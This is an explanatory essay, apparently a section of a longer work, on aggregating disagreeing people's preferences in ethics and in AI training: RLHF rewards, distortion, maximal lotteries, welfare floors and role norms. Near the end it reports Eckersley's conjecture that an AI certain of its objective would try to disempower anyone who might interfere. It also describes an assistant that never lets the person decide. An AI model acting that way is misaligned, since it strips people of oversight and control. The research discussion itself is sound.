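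Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved that this conflict is general. They assumed that a group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on their values. They also assumed that the group adopts any belief all its members share and never chooses an option when every member prefers another. Under these assumptions, the group must always adopt the beliefs of one particular member.

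The duel gives an idea of why. Suppose society adopts the first man's beliefs and gives his utility a weight of 1 and the second man's a weight of x. Its expected utility from the duel is

0.9·(1 − 5x) + 0.1·(x − 5) = 0.4 − 4.4x.

Society will agree with the two men only if x is below 1/11. If a loss were worth −8.9 instead of −5, both men would still want to fight, but x would have to be below about 0.0013. As the value of a loss approaches −9, where both men become indifferent, the upper limit on x falls to zero. So if society has to endorse every duel of this kind that both men want, it must ignore the second man's utility.

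Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, found the same pattern in a more general setting. If society must share every strict preference that everyone has, only dictatorial rules are possible. If it must also follow one person's preference whenever the others are indifferent, no rule is possible. In the example, x would then have to be both zero and greater than zero. Exceptions can occur when some people's utilities or beliefs are weighted sums of other people's.

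Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, later argued that we shouldn't expect society to follow unanimous preferences like these. He describes a poor country considering a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect it to end their traditional way of life. The rest want it because they expect it to bring a little more convenience and leave their traditions intact. Each group would oppose the bridge if they accepted the other's prediction. Mongin calls their agreement "spurious unanimity" and argues that it gives an outsider no reason to pay for the bridge.

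Gilboa and colleagues therefore apply Harsanyi's condition only to options whose probabilities everyone agrees on. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, society must be indifferent too. They prove that society's utility function is then a weighted sum of individual utility functions, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and that society's beliefs are a weighted sum of individual beliefs. With equal weights, society gives each duellist a 50% chance of winning and values the duel at −4. Under this restriction, the two men's agreement to fight is not by itself a reason for society to favour the duel, though the restriction doesn't rule the duel out.

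*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a related test. A unanimous preference counts only if everyone could share the same belief and still have that preference. The duel fails this test, but trade based on different tastes passes it. If Mia has a strawberry but prefers an apple, and Noel has an apple but prefers a strawberry, they can both gain by swapping without disagreeing about any fact.

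Agreement on probabilities can still be misleading, as an example of Mongin's shows. Suppose 10% of the balls in an urn are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Both then report a 10% chance that the number of white balls drawn was even, counting zero as even. Someone who drew a black ball would have said 90%, so both must have drawn white, and the number is certainly even.

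*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) uses this kind of case to argue against the 2004 proposal. Because both people agree on 10%, society would have to follow their shared preference for betting against an even number, and would certainly lose. The natural remedy is to let people share what they know before anyone combines their preferences. This may not be enough if they can't settle on exact probabilities. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows that one version of the unanimity condition can then conflict with respecting everyone's tastes, even if they all consider the same set of probabilities possible.

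These results don't make the four-step argument work, because it relies only on differences in what people want. The duellists want opposite outcomes, but if they agreed on their chances of winning, they would not both choose to fight, and Harsanyi's theorem would apply to them.

### Does adding people up ignore that they are separate?

Someone could accept that a weighted sum exists and still deny that we should maximise it. The philosopher John Rawls objected that "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons". A visit to the dentist hurts now but benefits the same person later. When society burdens one person to benefit another, the burdened person may get nothing in return. Robert Nozick similarly pointed out that the person who makes the sacrifice has only one life.

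Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, reply that the people who would benefit also have only one life each. Anyone who supports taxing high earners to help people in need already accepts that we may sometimes burden one person for another's sake. They also point out that many arguments for utilitarianism don't treat society as one large person. Rawls's objection applies more strongly to Harsanyi's theorem, because the theorem requires the social ranking to follow the same axioms as one person's choices.

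A deeper worry is that adding up utilities treats people as replaceable. Chappell and Meissner imagine a utilitarian, Connie, who has only enough antidote to save one of two poisoned people. Total utility will be the same whichever she saves, so she feels completely indifferent, as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Her indifference seems to be a serious moral mistake.

Chappell answers that utilitarians can value each person's happiness separately. On this view, my happiness, yours and everyone else's are separate goods that matter equally, not parts of a single good called "total happiness". Connie should then feel torn, because each person gives her a strong reason to save them, and she should regret the death of the one she can't save. Similarly, someone who loves every painting in a collection might use one to smother a fire that threatens five others, and still regret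 losing it. This fits Harsanyi's formula, in which each person has their own term and the sum only determines which outcome is better.

The answer explains how Connie should feel but doesn't change what she should do, so it won't satisfy someone who objects to the sacrifice itself. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines that Jones has had an accident in a television station and will be in severe pain for an hour unless the engineers interrupt the broadcast of a football match. If Jones's pain counts as −1,000 and the interruption counts as −0.01 for each viewer, total utility is higher if Jones is left in pain once there are more than 100,000 viewers, yet to many people the number of viewers seems irrelevant.

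Derek Parfit suggested that we should help Jones because he is much worse off than the viewers. We could then keep adding up benefits but give more weight to his. However, whatever finite weight we gave his benefit, the total benefit to a large enough audience would still exceed it.

Parfit also argued that refusing to add up small benefits can leave everyone worse off. Suppose a community has just over a million members, and we can either give one of them an extra year of life or give everyone else an extra minute. If we face this choice once for each member, always choosing the minutes gives everyone about a million minutes, or roughly two years, instead of the one year they would gain if we always chose the year.

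Chappell and Meissner think this supports choosing the minutes even when the choice arises only once, because the value of each choice doesn't depend on the others. But a critic who cares about compensation can reject this step, because each person who misses out on a year gets two years' worth of minutes in return only if the choice is repeated for everybody. If it arises just once, one person loses a year and gets nothing back.

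This objection would apply even if evolution had made everyone exactly alike, because Jones would still be the one in pain and the viewers' enjoyment would still not compensate him.

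## What happens when an AI learns one reward from people who disagree?

Developers who train a chatbot on people's judgements also need a social objective, because they have to turn many people's preferences into one score for each answer. They usually collect people's comparisons between answers and fit a statistical model to them, rather than choosing a weight for each person's utility, as Harsanyi's theorem would allow. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what objective this produces when people disagree.

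### How comparisons become a reward

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has four steps:

1. A language model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. A person, known as an annotator, reads two of them and picks the better one.
3. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a number.
4. They train the language model to produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

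The third step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model. If answers y and z have rewards r(y) and r(z), the model gives the chance that an annotator picks y as

σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

A gap of 0 gives a chance of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. If there are only two answers and annotators pick y 70% of the time, the best fit is a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

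The Bradley–Terry formula has one reward for each answer and no term for who is choosing. Annotators might pick y over z 70% of the time because they all find y slightly better but often misjudge, or because 70% of them always want y and the rest always want z. The formula describes only the first case. Halpern and colleagues point out that the method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common truth. This amounts to assuming a shared utility function, which is reasonable when annotators are checking arithmetic but much less so when they are judging how blunt an answer should be.

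Training produces a reward for every answer even if the assumption is false. Developers therefore still get an objective when people disagree, but it may not be the one they wanted.

### Rewards follow Borda scores

An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem that ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score in the ideal case, where developers have unlimited comparisons and the reward model can give each answer any number.

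The proof is short. If y wins more often than the model predicts, raising r(y) improves the fit, and if it wins less often, lowering r(y) does. At the best fit, y's predicted average win rate must therefore equal its actual one:

Borda(y) = the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over the alternatives z.

The right-hand side rises with r(y), so a higher Borda score always goes with a higher reward.

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, while the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Every annotator always picks the answer they prefer.

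| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

Most people prefer A to either alternative, but B gets the highest reward. The fitted model predicts that annotators will pick B over A 58% of the time, when only 40% do, because three rewards can't match all three win rates.

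Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda scores favour broad acceptability. B is nobody's last choice, whereas 40% of people like A least. Critics of the Borda rule complain that it rewards bland compromises over distinctive answers that some people love and others hate. B could still be the better choice if the people who prefer A do so only slightly, but the rankings don't show how strong their preference is.

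B's lead also depends on C. Without C in the comparisons, A would get the higher reward, so the method violates Arrow's independence condition. This matters for language models because they often produce many versions of the same answer. If we add three rewordings of A that annotators can't tell from the original, A's average becomes 54% and B's 52%, so A overtakes B although nobody's opinion has changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, though someone still has to decide which answers count as close.

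Many developers record only the majority's choice for each pair before fitting the rewards. The fitted rewards then rank answers by how many pairwise majority votes they win, which puts A first. But a 60% majority gets the same label as a unanimous vote.

### When a minority cares more

Suppose 70% of people prefer y to z by 1 unit of utility, and 30% prefer z to y by 4 units, on a common scale. Among 100 people, choosing y over z leaves the 70 who prefer y better off by 70 units in total and the other 30 worse off by 120, so total utility is higher with z.

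Each person now picks between the answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using their own utilities. The share of comparisons that y wins is

0.7·σ(1) + 0.3·σ(−4) = 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 0.517.

y wins 51.7% of the comparisons, so its reward is about 0.07 higher than z's. The curve σ flattens as preferences get stronger. A preference of 1 unit moves someone's chance of picking y from 50% to 73%, while a preference of 4 units the other way moves it from 50% to 2%. The second person's preference is four times as strong but has only about twice the influence. If everyone always picked the answer they preferred, each person would have the same influence and y would win 70% of the comparisons.

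Training the language model can magnify the small gap in rewards. In the ideal case, the trained model's chance of giving an answer is proportional to its original chance multiplied by e^(k·r), where r is the reward and k measures how strongly developers train the model towards higher reward. If the model originally gave y and z equally often and k is 50, it gives y about 97% of the time after training.

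Someone who worries about Nozick's utility monster may welcome the limit on each person's influence. However much the monster gains from z, the most it can do is pick z every time, so it can't outweigh everybody else. But developers who accept the limit for this reason have given up maximising total utility.

The example also assumes that people with stronger preferences choose more consistently. An annotator who picks z 98% of the time might care strongly, or might just be good at noticing small differences, as Fay is with levels of comfort.

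### Why more comparisons may not reveal the total

In a second hypothetical population, everyone prefers y by 0.0686 units. Here too, y wins 51.7% of comparisons, but this time total utility favours y. If each annotator makes only one comparison, the two populations produce the same pattern of data, however many annotators there are, so no method can determine from these data which answer has the greater total utility.

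Halpern and colleagues note that this problem arises whenever the curve linking utility differences to choices isn't a straight line. If the chance of picking y were 0.5 plus a tenth of the difference in utility, the divided population would pick y 45% of the time. The win rate would then depend only on the average difference and would correctly rank z above y.

A second comparison from each person can distinguish the uniform population from the divided one. Suppose everyone judges the same pair twice and makes independent mistakes. A person's two choices would agree about 50% of the time in the uniform population and about 71% of the time in the divided one, because most people there have a clear favourite.

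Agreement rates alone don't always determine total utility. Halpern and colleagues report that more can be learned when each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's known features, such as its length or tone. Under mild further conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people and how common each type is. Developers could then choose an objective such as total utility, or the product of utilities, which favours more equal outcomes. In a related model, asking people to pick the best of three answers also gives nearly complete information.

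Some of these results assume that people always pick the answer they prefer, in which case developers still have to choose a common unit.

If developers did have each person's utility function, combining them could be simple. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that RLHF largely sidesteps the question of how to combine them. They appeal to Harsanyi's theorem and take a weighted sum. For example, if Carol and Dan count equally, their joint objective weights food and company at 0.5 each, and the restaurant and the party tie at 7.5. The developers would still have to decide that the two should count equally.

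### How much utility can be lost?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how far a method can fall short of the best possible average utility. It puts everyone's utilities between 0 and 1, and divides the best possible average by the average the method achieves. A method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take in any population, given unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means people may get only half the average utility they could have had.

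The result depends on how reliably people pick the answer they prefer. Gölz and colleagues write the chance of picking y over z as σ(β × the difference in utility), where a larger β means more reliable choices. To fit the 70/30 example to this scale, suppose y is worth 0.25 to its supporters, z is worth 1 to its supporters, and each group gets 0 from the other answer. Then β is 4. The average utility is 0.175 for y and 0.3 for z, so choosing y gives a ratio of 0.3/0.175, or about 1.71.

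When each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is 2.07 when β is 4 and close to β/2 when β is large. To see why, suppose there are hundreds of answers. About 9.4% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.05. Every comparison then splits 50–50, so the data contain no clue about which answer is special. That answer has an average utility of 0.094, while each of the others has 0.045. A method that misses it therefore achieves less than half of what was possible.

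Collecting several comparisons from each person doesn't automatically improve the guarantee. Gölz and colleagues show that the same limit applies to RLHF and to any other method that, when one answer loses a majority vote against every alternative, picks that answer no more often than a random draw would. To do better, developers would need a different kind of method, such as one that uses the connections between each person's choices.

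If developers don't penalise the language model for moving away from its original behaviour, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the expression above, or 4.3 when β is 4. For large β, the distortion is at least roughly β, about twice the theoretical minimum. With the penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

Suppose β is 8 and there are three answers, a, b and c. A minority of 0.2% values b at 1 and the other two at 0, while everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.125 and b at 0. Nearly all the comparisons involve c, but the original language model almost never gives c and gives a and b equally often. Answer b beats c in 0.23% of comparisons and a beats c in 0.19%, so b gets a higher reward than a. The penalty keeps the language model from moving to c, so it moves to b, even though the average utility of a is about 0.125 and that of b is only 0.002, a ratio of about 62.

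Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that such large losses come from a mismatch between the answers annotators compare and the answers the original model tends to give. They study a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards. When the two sets of answers follow the same distribution, this version's distortion grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor. According to the paper's plain-language summary, a mismatch makes some loss unavoidable, but the loss is fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

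The example with b and c needs an extreme mismatch, so the reply seems right about the exponential losses. But the smaller loss from not knowing how strongly people feel remains. These figures are worst cases, and a typical population may lose much less.

### When everyone prefers the answer with the lower reward

If everyone prefers one answer to another, a reward model that can give any number to any answer will give the preferred one a higher reward. In practice, a reward model also has to score answers that no annotator has seen, so it calculates rewards from features of the text. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that the unanimous preference can then be violated by linear reward models, which multiply each feature by a fixed weight and add up the results.

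*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains how this happens, and the following case adapts its example. Suppose we measure detail and warmth relative to a short answer. Group 1, which makes up 60% of the people, values an answer at the sum of its detail and warmth. Group 2 dislikes detail and doesn't care about warmth. Everyone compares every pair of answers and always picks the one they prefer.

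| | Detail | Warmth | Value to group 1 | Value to group 2 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.51 |
| Medium answer | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.31 |
| Short answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short answer, reworded | −0.001 | 0.0015 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | −0.00004 |

Both groups prefer the reworded short answer to the original, but the reworded one gets a lower reward. The best-fitting weights are about 0.20 for detail and 0.11 for warmth. These weights depend mostly on the comparisons between clearly different answers, where the groups disagree. The two short answers are so alike that getting their order wrong barely worsens the fit.

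A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can still fail if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or comes from a small neural network with limits on its parameters. They also show that linear rewards satisfy unanimity under idealised conditions, where the compared answers always differ by the same amount and differ in every direction equally often. Even then, the rewards can contradict a consistent set of majority preferences.

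The loss in the table is trivial because the two short answers are almost the same. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, looked for such failures in real data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that helps groups find common ground. For each topic, five people had ranked four statements. A linear Bradley–Terry reward, fitted to 500 sampled topics, reversed 2.24% of the pairs on which all five agreed and 22.71% of the pairs on which only a majority agreed.

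Nasipuri and colleagues then fitted a linear reward designed to avoid such reversals, which cut the two figures to 0.44% and 1.72%. So most of the reversals came from the fitting method, not because a linear reward couldn't match these preferences. The figures cover only statements the researchers used for fitting, and results might differ for new ones.

### Choosing answers by lottery

A single ranking can't reproduce a majority cycle, so some researchers skip the reward and work directly with the win rates. One way to do this is with a maximal lottery, which assigns each answer a probability of being given. If we draw one answer from it and another from any other lottery, people prefer the first at least as often as the second.

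Suppose A beats B in 60% of comparisons, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 60%. The maximal lottery gives A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. Against B, A wins by a margin of 20 percentage points and C loses by 40, but A comes up twice as often as C, so the two cancel out. The margins also cancel against A and against C. A Bradley–Terry reward model would rank B first, because B has the highest average win rate, 55%.

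In Nash learning from human feedback, developers train a language model to produce answers that people would prefer to those of an opponent, in practice often another version of the same model. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, explain that if training includes no penalty for moving away from the original model, the ideal model wins at least half its comparisons against any rival. They describe the aim as not being dominated, rather than maximising a hidden utility function.

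Gölz and colleagues nevertheless prove that the method's worst-case distortion is the lowest any method can achieve with one comparison per person. This holds however developers choose the pairs and however close they keep the model to its original behaviour. When β is 8, this worst case is a factor of about 4, compared with 62 in the example of RLHF.

The guarantee still allows a poor choice in the 70/30 example, because the ratio of 1.71 is within the limit of 2.07. When majority preferences don't form a cycle, the maximal lottery always picks the majority's choice, however small the majority. Here y wins 51.7% of comparisons, so the lottery picks y every time and the 30% who care more get nothing.

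It's also unclear whether training reaches the ideal lottery. Cai and colleagues report that for some algorithms, the proof covers only the average of all the versions produced during training, while for others, the final version is guaranteed to approach the ideal. Near-copies of an answer can still change a maximal lottery, although exact copies can't.

### Measuring the effect on different groups

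Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, studied direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They object that it assumes all preferences have the same fixed strength, so common but weak preferences can outweigh rare but strong ones. In two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, they measured the margin by which a trained model gave more probability to the answers annotators preferred than to those they rejected. This margin tended to be smaller for education groups that had supplied fewer comparisons, a difference that the overall average concealed.

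Imai and colleagues replace the fixed strength with a range of strengths estimated from the data during training. They report a gain of 11.2 points in overall performance on one small model, and better average margins across groups in PRISM. But their formula averages over the same range for every comparison. This replaces the curve σ with another curve that everyone shares, so developers still can't tell whether z's supporters care more.

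Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people to measure the loss of utility. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings, trained several methods, but not RLHF, on these comparisons, and checked the results against the ratings of people left out of the training. They did this for the whole population and for overlapping groups defined by traits such as age, gender and coffee expertise.

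| Method | Distortion in the worst-affected group |
|---|---|
| Nash learning for the whole population | 1.28 |
| Serving a coffee at random | 1.12 |
| Learning that takes account of each person's groups | 1.08 |

Nash learning gave the population higher average utility than choosing coffees at random, but it gave several groups less than random choice did. The worst-affected group would have received about 28% more utility from the fixed mix of coffees that suited it best. A method with the best worst-case guarantee for a population can therefore leave some people worse off than random choice would.

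These figures treat ratings as utilities, but people may use the same scale differently. If everyone in a group gave half as many points for the same pleasure, the group's ratio would stay the same, but it could change if only the people who liked one coffee rated it cautiously.

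## What should an AI aim at when people want different things?

RLHF gives a chatbot one objective even when annotators disagree, although nobody has decided how much each annotator should count. There are at least five other proposals for what an AI that serves many people should aim at. We can compare them by which kind of single function each one keeps: a shared function that describes what everyone wants, a common scale for comparing people's utilities, or a social objective that ranks outcomes for everyone.

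| What the AI aims at | Shared function | Common scale | Social objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people would agree on if they knew more | Hoped for, after reflection | Not needed where people agree | Kept where people agree |
| The largest weighted total, with limits on harm | Given up | Needed | Kept |
| A ranking that leaves some comparisons open | Given up | Needed in one version | Kept in part |
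| Agreed norms for each AI's role | Given up | Not needed | Given up |
| Each user's own aims, within common limits | Given up | Not stated | Given up, at least openly |

### What people would want if they knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, proposed in 2004 that a very powerful AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Suppose you want a diamond that is in box B, but you choose box A because you wrongly think the diamond is there. In Yudkowsky's terms, your decision is to take box A, but your volition is to have box B. To extrapolate humanity's volition, the AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up together for longer. It would then act only where these predicted wishes cohere, or broadly agree.

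Knowing more would remove some disagreements but could create others. If two duellists who both wanted to fight knew who would win, the loser would no longer want to. So Yudkowsky needed a reason to expect that people's wishes would converge.

The reason was what Yudkowsky called "the psychological unity of humankind" in a 2008 essay. He used the argument, familiar from Tooby and Cosmides, that complex mental machinery must be nearly universal in a species that reproduces sexually. Kaj Sotala's 2010 reply, *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind*, accepted that new complex machinery takes a very long time to evolve, but pointed out that simple genetic changes can spread much faster and alter how the existing machinery works.

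Small differences of this kind are enough to cause conflict. If growing up together had halved the gap between Carol's and Dan's weights, Carol would give food a weight of 0.55 and company 0.45, and Dan would do the reverse. Carol would still prefer the restaurant, by 7.75 to 7.25, and Dan would still prefer the party by the same margin.

Having the same kind of mind wouldn't guarantee agreement either. Ann and Beth could have identical minds and each want the last slice of cake for herself. For their wishes to cohere, they would have to come to care about something they can both endorse, such as taking turns. Reflection might lead them to that.

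Yudkowsky can answer that the AI would leave alone whatever people still disagreed about. A harder problem is that there may be no single answer to what someone would want if they knew more. They might settle on one view if they read about the suffering of farmed animals before the lives of farming families, and on another if they read in the opposite order. Whoever designs the extrapolation would then be choosing between these views, and nobody could check the result against what the person actually came to think.

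A more recent proposal is to ground value learning in evolutionary psychology instead. This could give an AI a good first guess about a stranger, who probably dislikes hunger and wants their children to be safe. But people who all want their own children to be safe can still compete for the same school place. Evolutionary psychology may therefore help an AI predict what people want, but not decide whose wants should prevail.

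### The largest total, with a floor for each person

Wojtowicz and colleagues do not expect people to agree. They start from Harsanyi's weighted sum and look for a way to maximise it without letting anyone lose too much. Each person's utility is again a weighted sum of an answer's features. The AI's "impact" is then a list of numbers, one for each feature, recording how much more of that feature its choices provide, on average, than choosing at random between the two answers on offer. If ψ is this list and θₙ is the list of weights that person n gives to the features, person n's welfare is

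Uₙ = θₙ · ψ,

which means multiplying each feature's impact by the person's weight for it and adding up the results.

The set of possible impacts is convex, meaning any mixture of two possible impacts is also possible. Developers can therefore use standard methods to search this set for the impact with the largest weighted total, then work back to the model that has it. They can also set a minimum level of welfare for everyone.

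Suppose an AI answers two kinds of question equally often, and its answers affect both Carol and Dan. It can answer each question with A or B.

| | Value of A over B to Carol | Value of A over B to Dan | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First kind of question | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| Second kind of question | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The total is largest if the AI always gives answer A. Compared with random answers, Carol then gains 1.75 per question on average, and Dan loses 0.5. If we require that neither does worse than with random answers, the AI should give A to only 75% of questions of the first kind. Carol then gains 1, Dan neither gains nor loses, and their total gain falls from 1.25 to 1.

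The floor has the same effect as raising Dan's weight from 1 to 1.5. At that weight, the two answers to the first kind of question tie, because 6 − 1.5 × 4 = 0. The AI can therefore mix them in whatever proportion the floor requires. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that floors always work by adding weight to the people who would otherwise fall below them.

This method still needs a common scale. If we double Dan's numbers and remove the floor, the AI should give B to the first kind of question, and Carol becomes the one who loses, by 1.25. The floor doesn't depend on the unit, because twice zero is still zero, but the unit affects how the AI divides everything above the floor. With Dan's numbers doubled and the floor in place, the AI should give A to about 42% of the first kind of question instead of 75%.

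Dan therefore has a reason to exaggerate. If he reports the doubled numbers when there is no floor, he gains 1.5 in his true units instead of losing 0.5. One way to prevent this is to pick a person at random for each question and give the answer they prefer, since exaggerating then changes nothing. This method reduces the total in this example to 0.75. In the worst case, almost all of the benefit can disappear, because a minority's strong preference counts for no more per person than the majority's weak one.

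Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the approach on people's choices about kidney allocation, the distribution of donated food, trolley problems and chatbot answers. They estimated each participant's utility function from that person's own choices, then calculated how each objective would affect everyone. The chatbot data covered 2,387 annotators, with the answers reduced to 15 features. Maximizing total utility, RLHF and following a person picked at random each left some annotators worse off than random choices would have. Adding a floor kept everyone at or above it but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it further. Most of this drop came from protecting a small number of people.

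In the kidney and food data, participants differed mainly in how strongly they preferred the same things, so the conflicts were milder than in the chatbot and trolley data. These results are calculated from estimated preferences, and no one has yet shown that a deployed chatbot would have the same effects. If the 15 features leave out something that matters to a person, such as whether an answer insults their religion, the calculation could put them above the floor when they are below it.

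Someone has to choose the weights and the floors, which gives that person a great deal of power. Wojtowicz and colleagues accept this, but reply that RLHF already involves such choices. In their model, if the training questions resemble the ones the AI will face, RLHF has the same average effect on people as picking a random annotator for each question and following their choice. A developer who gets three quarters of the comparisons on every question from one country therefore gives that country three quarters of the influence, intentionally or not. This is a good reason to state the weights openly, but it doesn't establish who should set them.

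### Leaving some comparisons open

An AI could also have an objective that doesn't rank every pair of outcomes. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should not have a utility function in the strict sense. The argument relies on population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. It doesn't rely on Arrow's theorem, which Eckersley thinks may not apply to these systems because an AI might be able to compare people's utilities.

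One of its theorems, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, has four conditions that each seem plausible but together produce a circular ranking. Suppose a life at welfare 1, 2 or 3 is barely worth living and a life at 100 is excellent.

| Step | Comparison | Why it seems right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ten people at 101 and a huge crowd at 1 is no worse than ten people at 100 | The ten gain, and the extra lives are worth living |
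| 2 | The same number of people, all at 2, is at least as good as that | Welfare is equal, and the crowd gains |
| 3 | The same number of people, all at 3, is better still | Everyone gains |
| 4 | Ten people at 100 is at least as good as the whole crowd at 3 | No number of barely worthwhile lives is better than a few excellent ones |

The first three steps imply that the crowd at 3 is better than the ten people at 100, which contradicts the fourth. Training an AI on human judgements doesn't avoid the problem, because people who accept all four steps will pass the contradiction on to the AI. An objective that ranks every outcome must violate at least one of the four steps.

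Eckersley suggests that the AI treat some of these comparisons as undecided. At least two must be undecided, because if only one were, the other three would settle it. Alternatively, the AI can assign a probability to each comparison. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of breaking them must add up to at least 1, and at least one must be 25% or more. For a circle with m steps, the 25% becomes 1/m.

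Eckersley's argument against a complete social objective does not depend on people wanting different things. The circle would arise even in a population of perfect copies, and the example assumes a common scale on which 2 is worse than 3 for anyone.

It is also unclear what the AI should do when it can't decide. Eckersley calls this the largest difficulty with leaving comparisons undecided and lists several possibilities, including doing nothing, choosing at random and asking a human supervisor, but finds none ideal. If a hospital's system can't rank two patients who need the same bed, doing nothing leaves both without it. A system that uses probabilities can at least choose an option when it is clearly the most likely to be best, and otherwise ask for help.

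Eckersley also conjectures that a powerful AI that is certain of its open-ended objective would almost always try to disempower anyone who might interfere, while an AI that is uncertain of its objective would tolerate others unless they threatened a wide range of objectives. That exception could be very broad, because anyone competing with the AI for energy or computing power would threaten nearly every objective it considered possible.

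*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) applies a similar idea to one person with conflicting values. Suppose Rosa is comparing two jobs. The first is worth 10 to her career and nothing to her family life, and the second is worth 9 to her family life and nothing to her career. If an AI's developers make her choose, she has to weigh career against family. Each time, her weight on career is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and the rest goes to family. She picks the first job whenever her weight on career is above 9/19, which happens about 63% of the time.

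Rosa can't compare the two jobs, but an AI that assumes she has a single utility function has to rank them for her. It would wrongly conclude that she slightly prefers the first job and makes a lot of mistakes, even though she would never pick a job that was worse for both her career and her family.

This matters for safety in the model, where an AI assistant can act at once, do nothing or let the person decide. If the assistant treats the person as unreliable and is certain of its own estimate of what she wants, it never lets her decide. In 1,000 simulated cases, an assistant that relied on a single best estimate never deferred. If people can say that two options are incomparable, the assistant no longer mistakes their hesitation for error. When the person is rational, neither acting at once nor doing nothing is then better than deferring on every one of her values.

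We could extend this from one person's values to many people's utilities, and have the AI prefer one answer to another only if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. This doesn't require a shared utility function or a common scale, but it would often leave the AI undecided. If each of 100 people has an independent 95% chance of preferring the first of two answers, all 100 prefer it only about 0.6% of the time. The AI would be undecided in almost every case, even though nearly everybody wants the same answer. A chatbot with millions of users would need some other rule for most of what it does.

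### Agreed norms for each role

People can agree on how an AI should behave without agreeing on what they want from life. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argued that developers need principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, and don't need to find the true moral theory. One approach he considered is to look for principles that many moral traditions already support, such as human rights. Another is to ask which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society.

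In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose that each AI should follow standards suited to its own social role, which everyone with a stake in it has negotiated and agreed on. For example, an AI assistant might book hospital appointments. Patients want early appointments and nurses want a manageable day, but they might still agree, for different reasons, that the assistant should book urgent cases first and never disclose one patient's records to another. They can agree on this without adding up their utilities.

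Part of the argument is that pooling preferences mixes up different kinds of judgement. An annotator may enjoy a rude joke and still mark it as unsuitable for a bank's helpdesk. The annotator is applying a norm for helpdesks, but a reward model is trained as if the choice showed what the annotator wants overall.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, add that a preference doesn't contain the reason behind it. Someone who scrolls through social media for hours may be looking for company or may be unable to stop, and their clicks would look the same either way. Writing values down as plain text also causes problems. An AI moderator that follows a written rule against slurs, for example, may ban members of a minority who are reclaiming one. Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to represent what people value together with their reasons, so that an assistant asked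 about health could find out whether the user wants a longer life or a livelier one. They acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical and that few people have built anything with it.

Agreement may be hard to reach, though. If every stakeholder has to accept a norm, any one of them can block it, and whatever happens in the meantime favours some people over others. If a majority is enough, the cycles that Condorcet described can return. Someone also has to decide who counts as a stakeholder.

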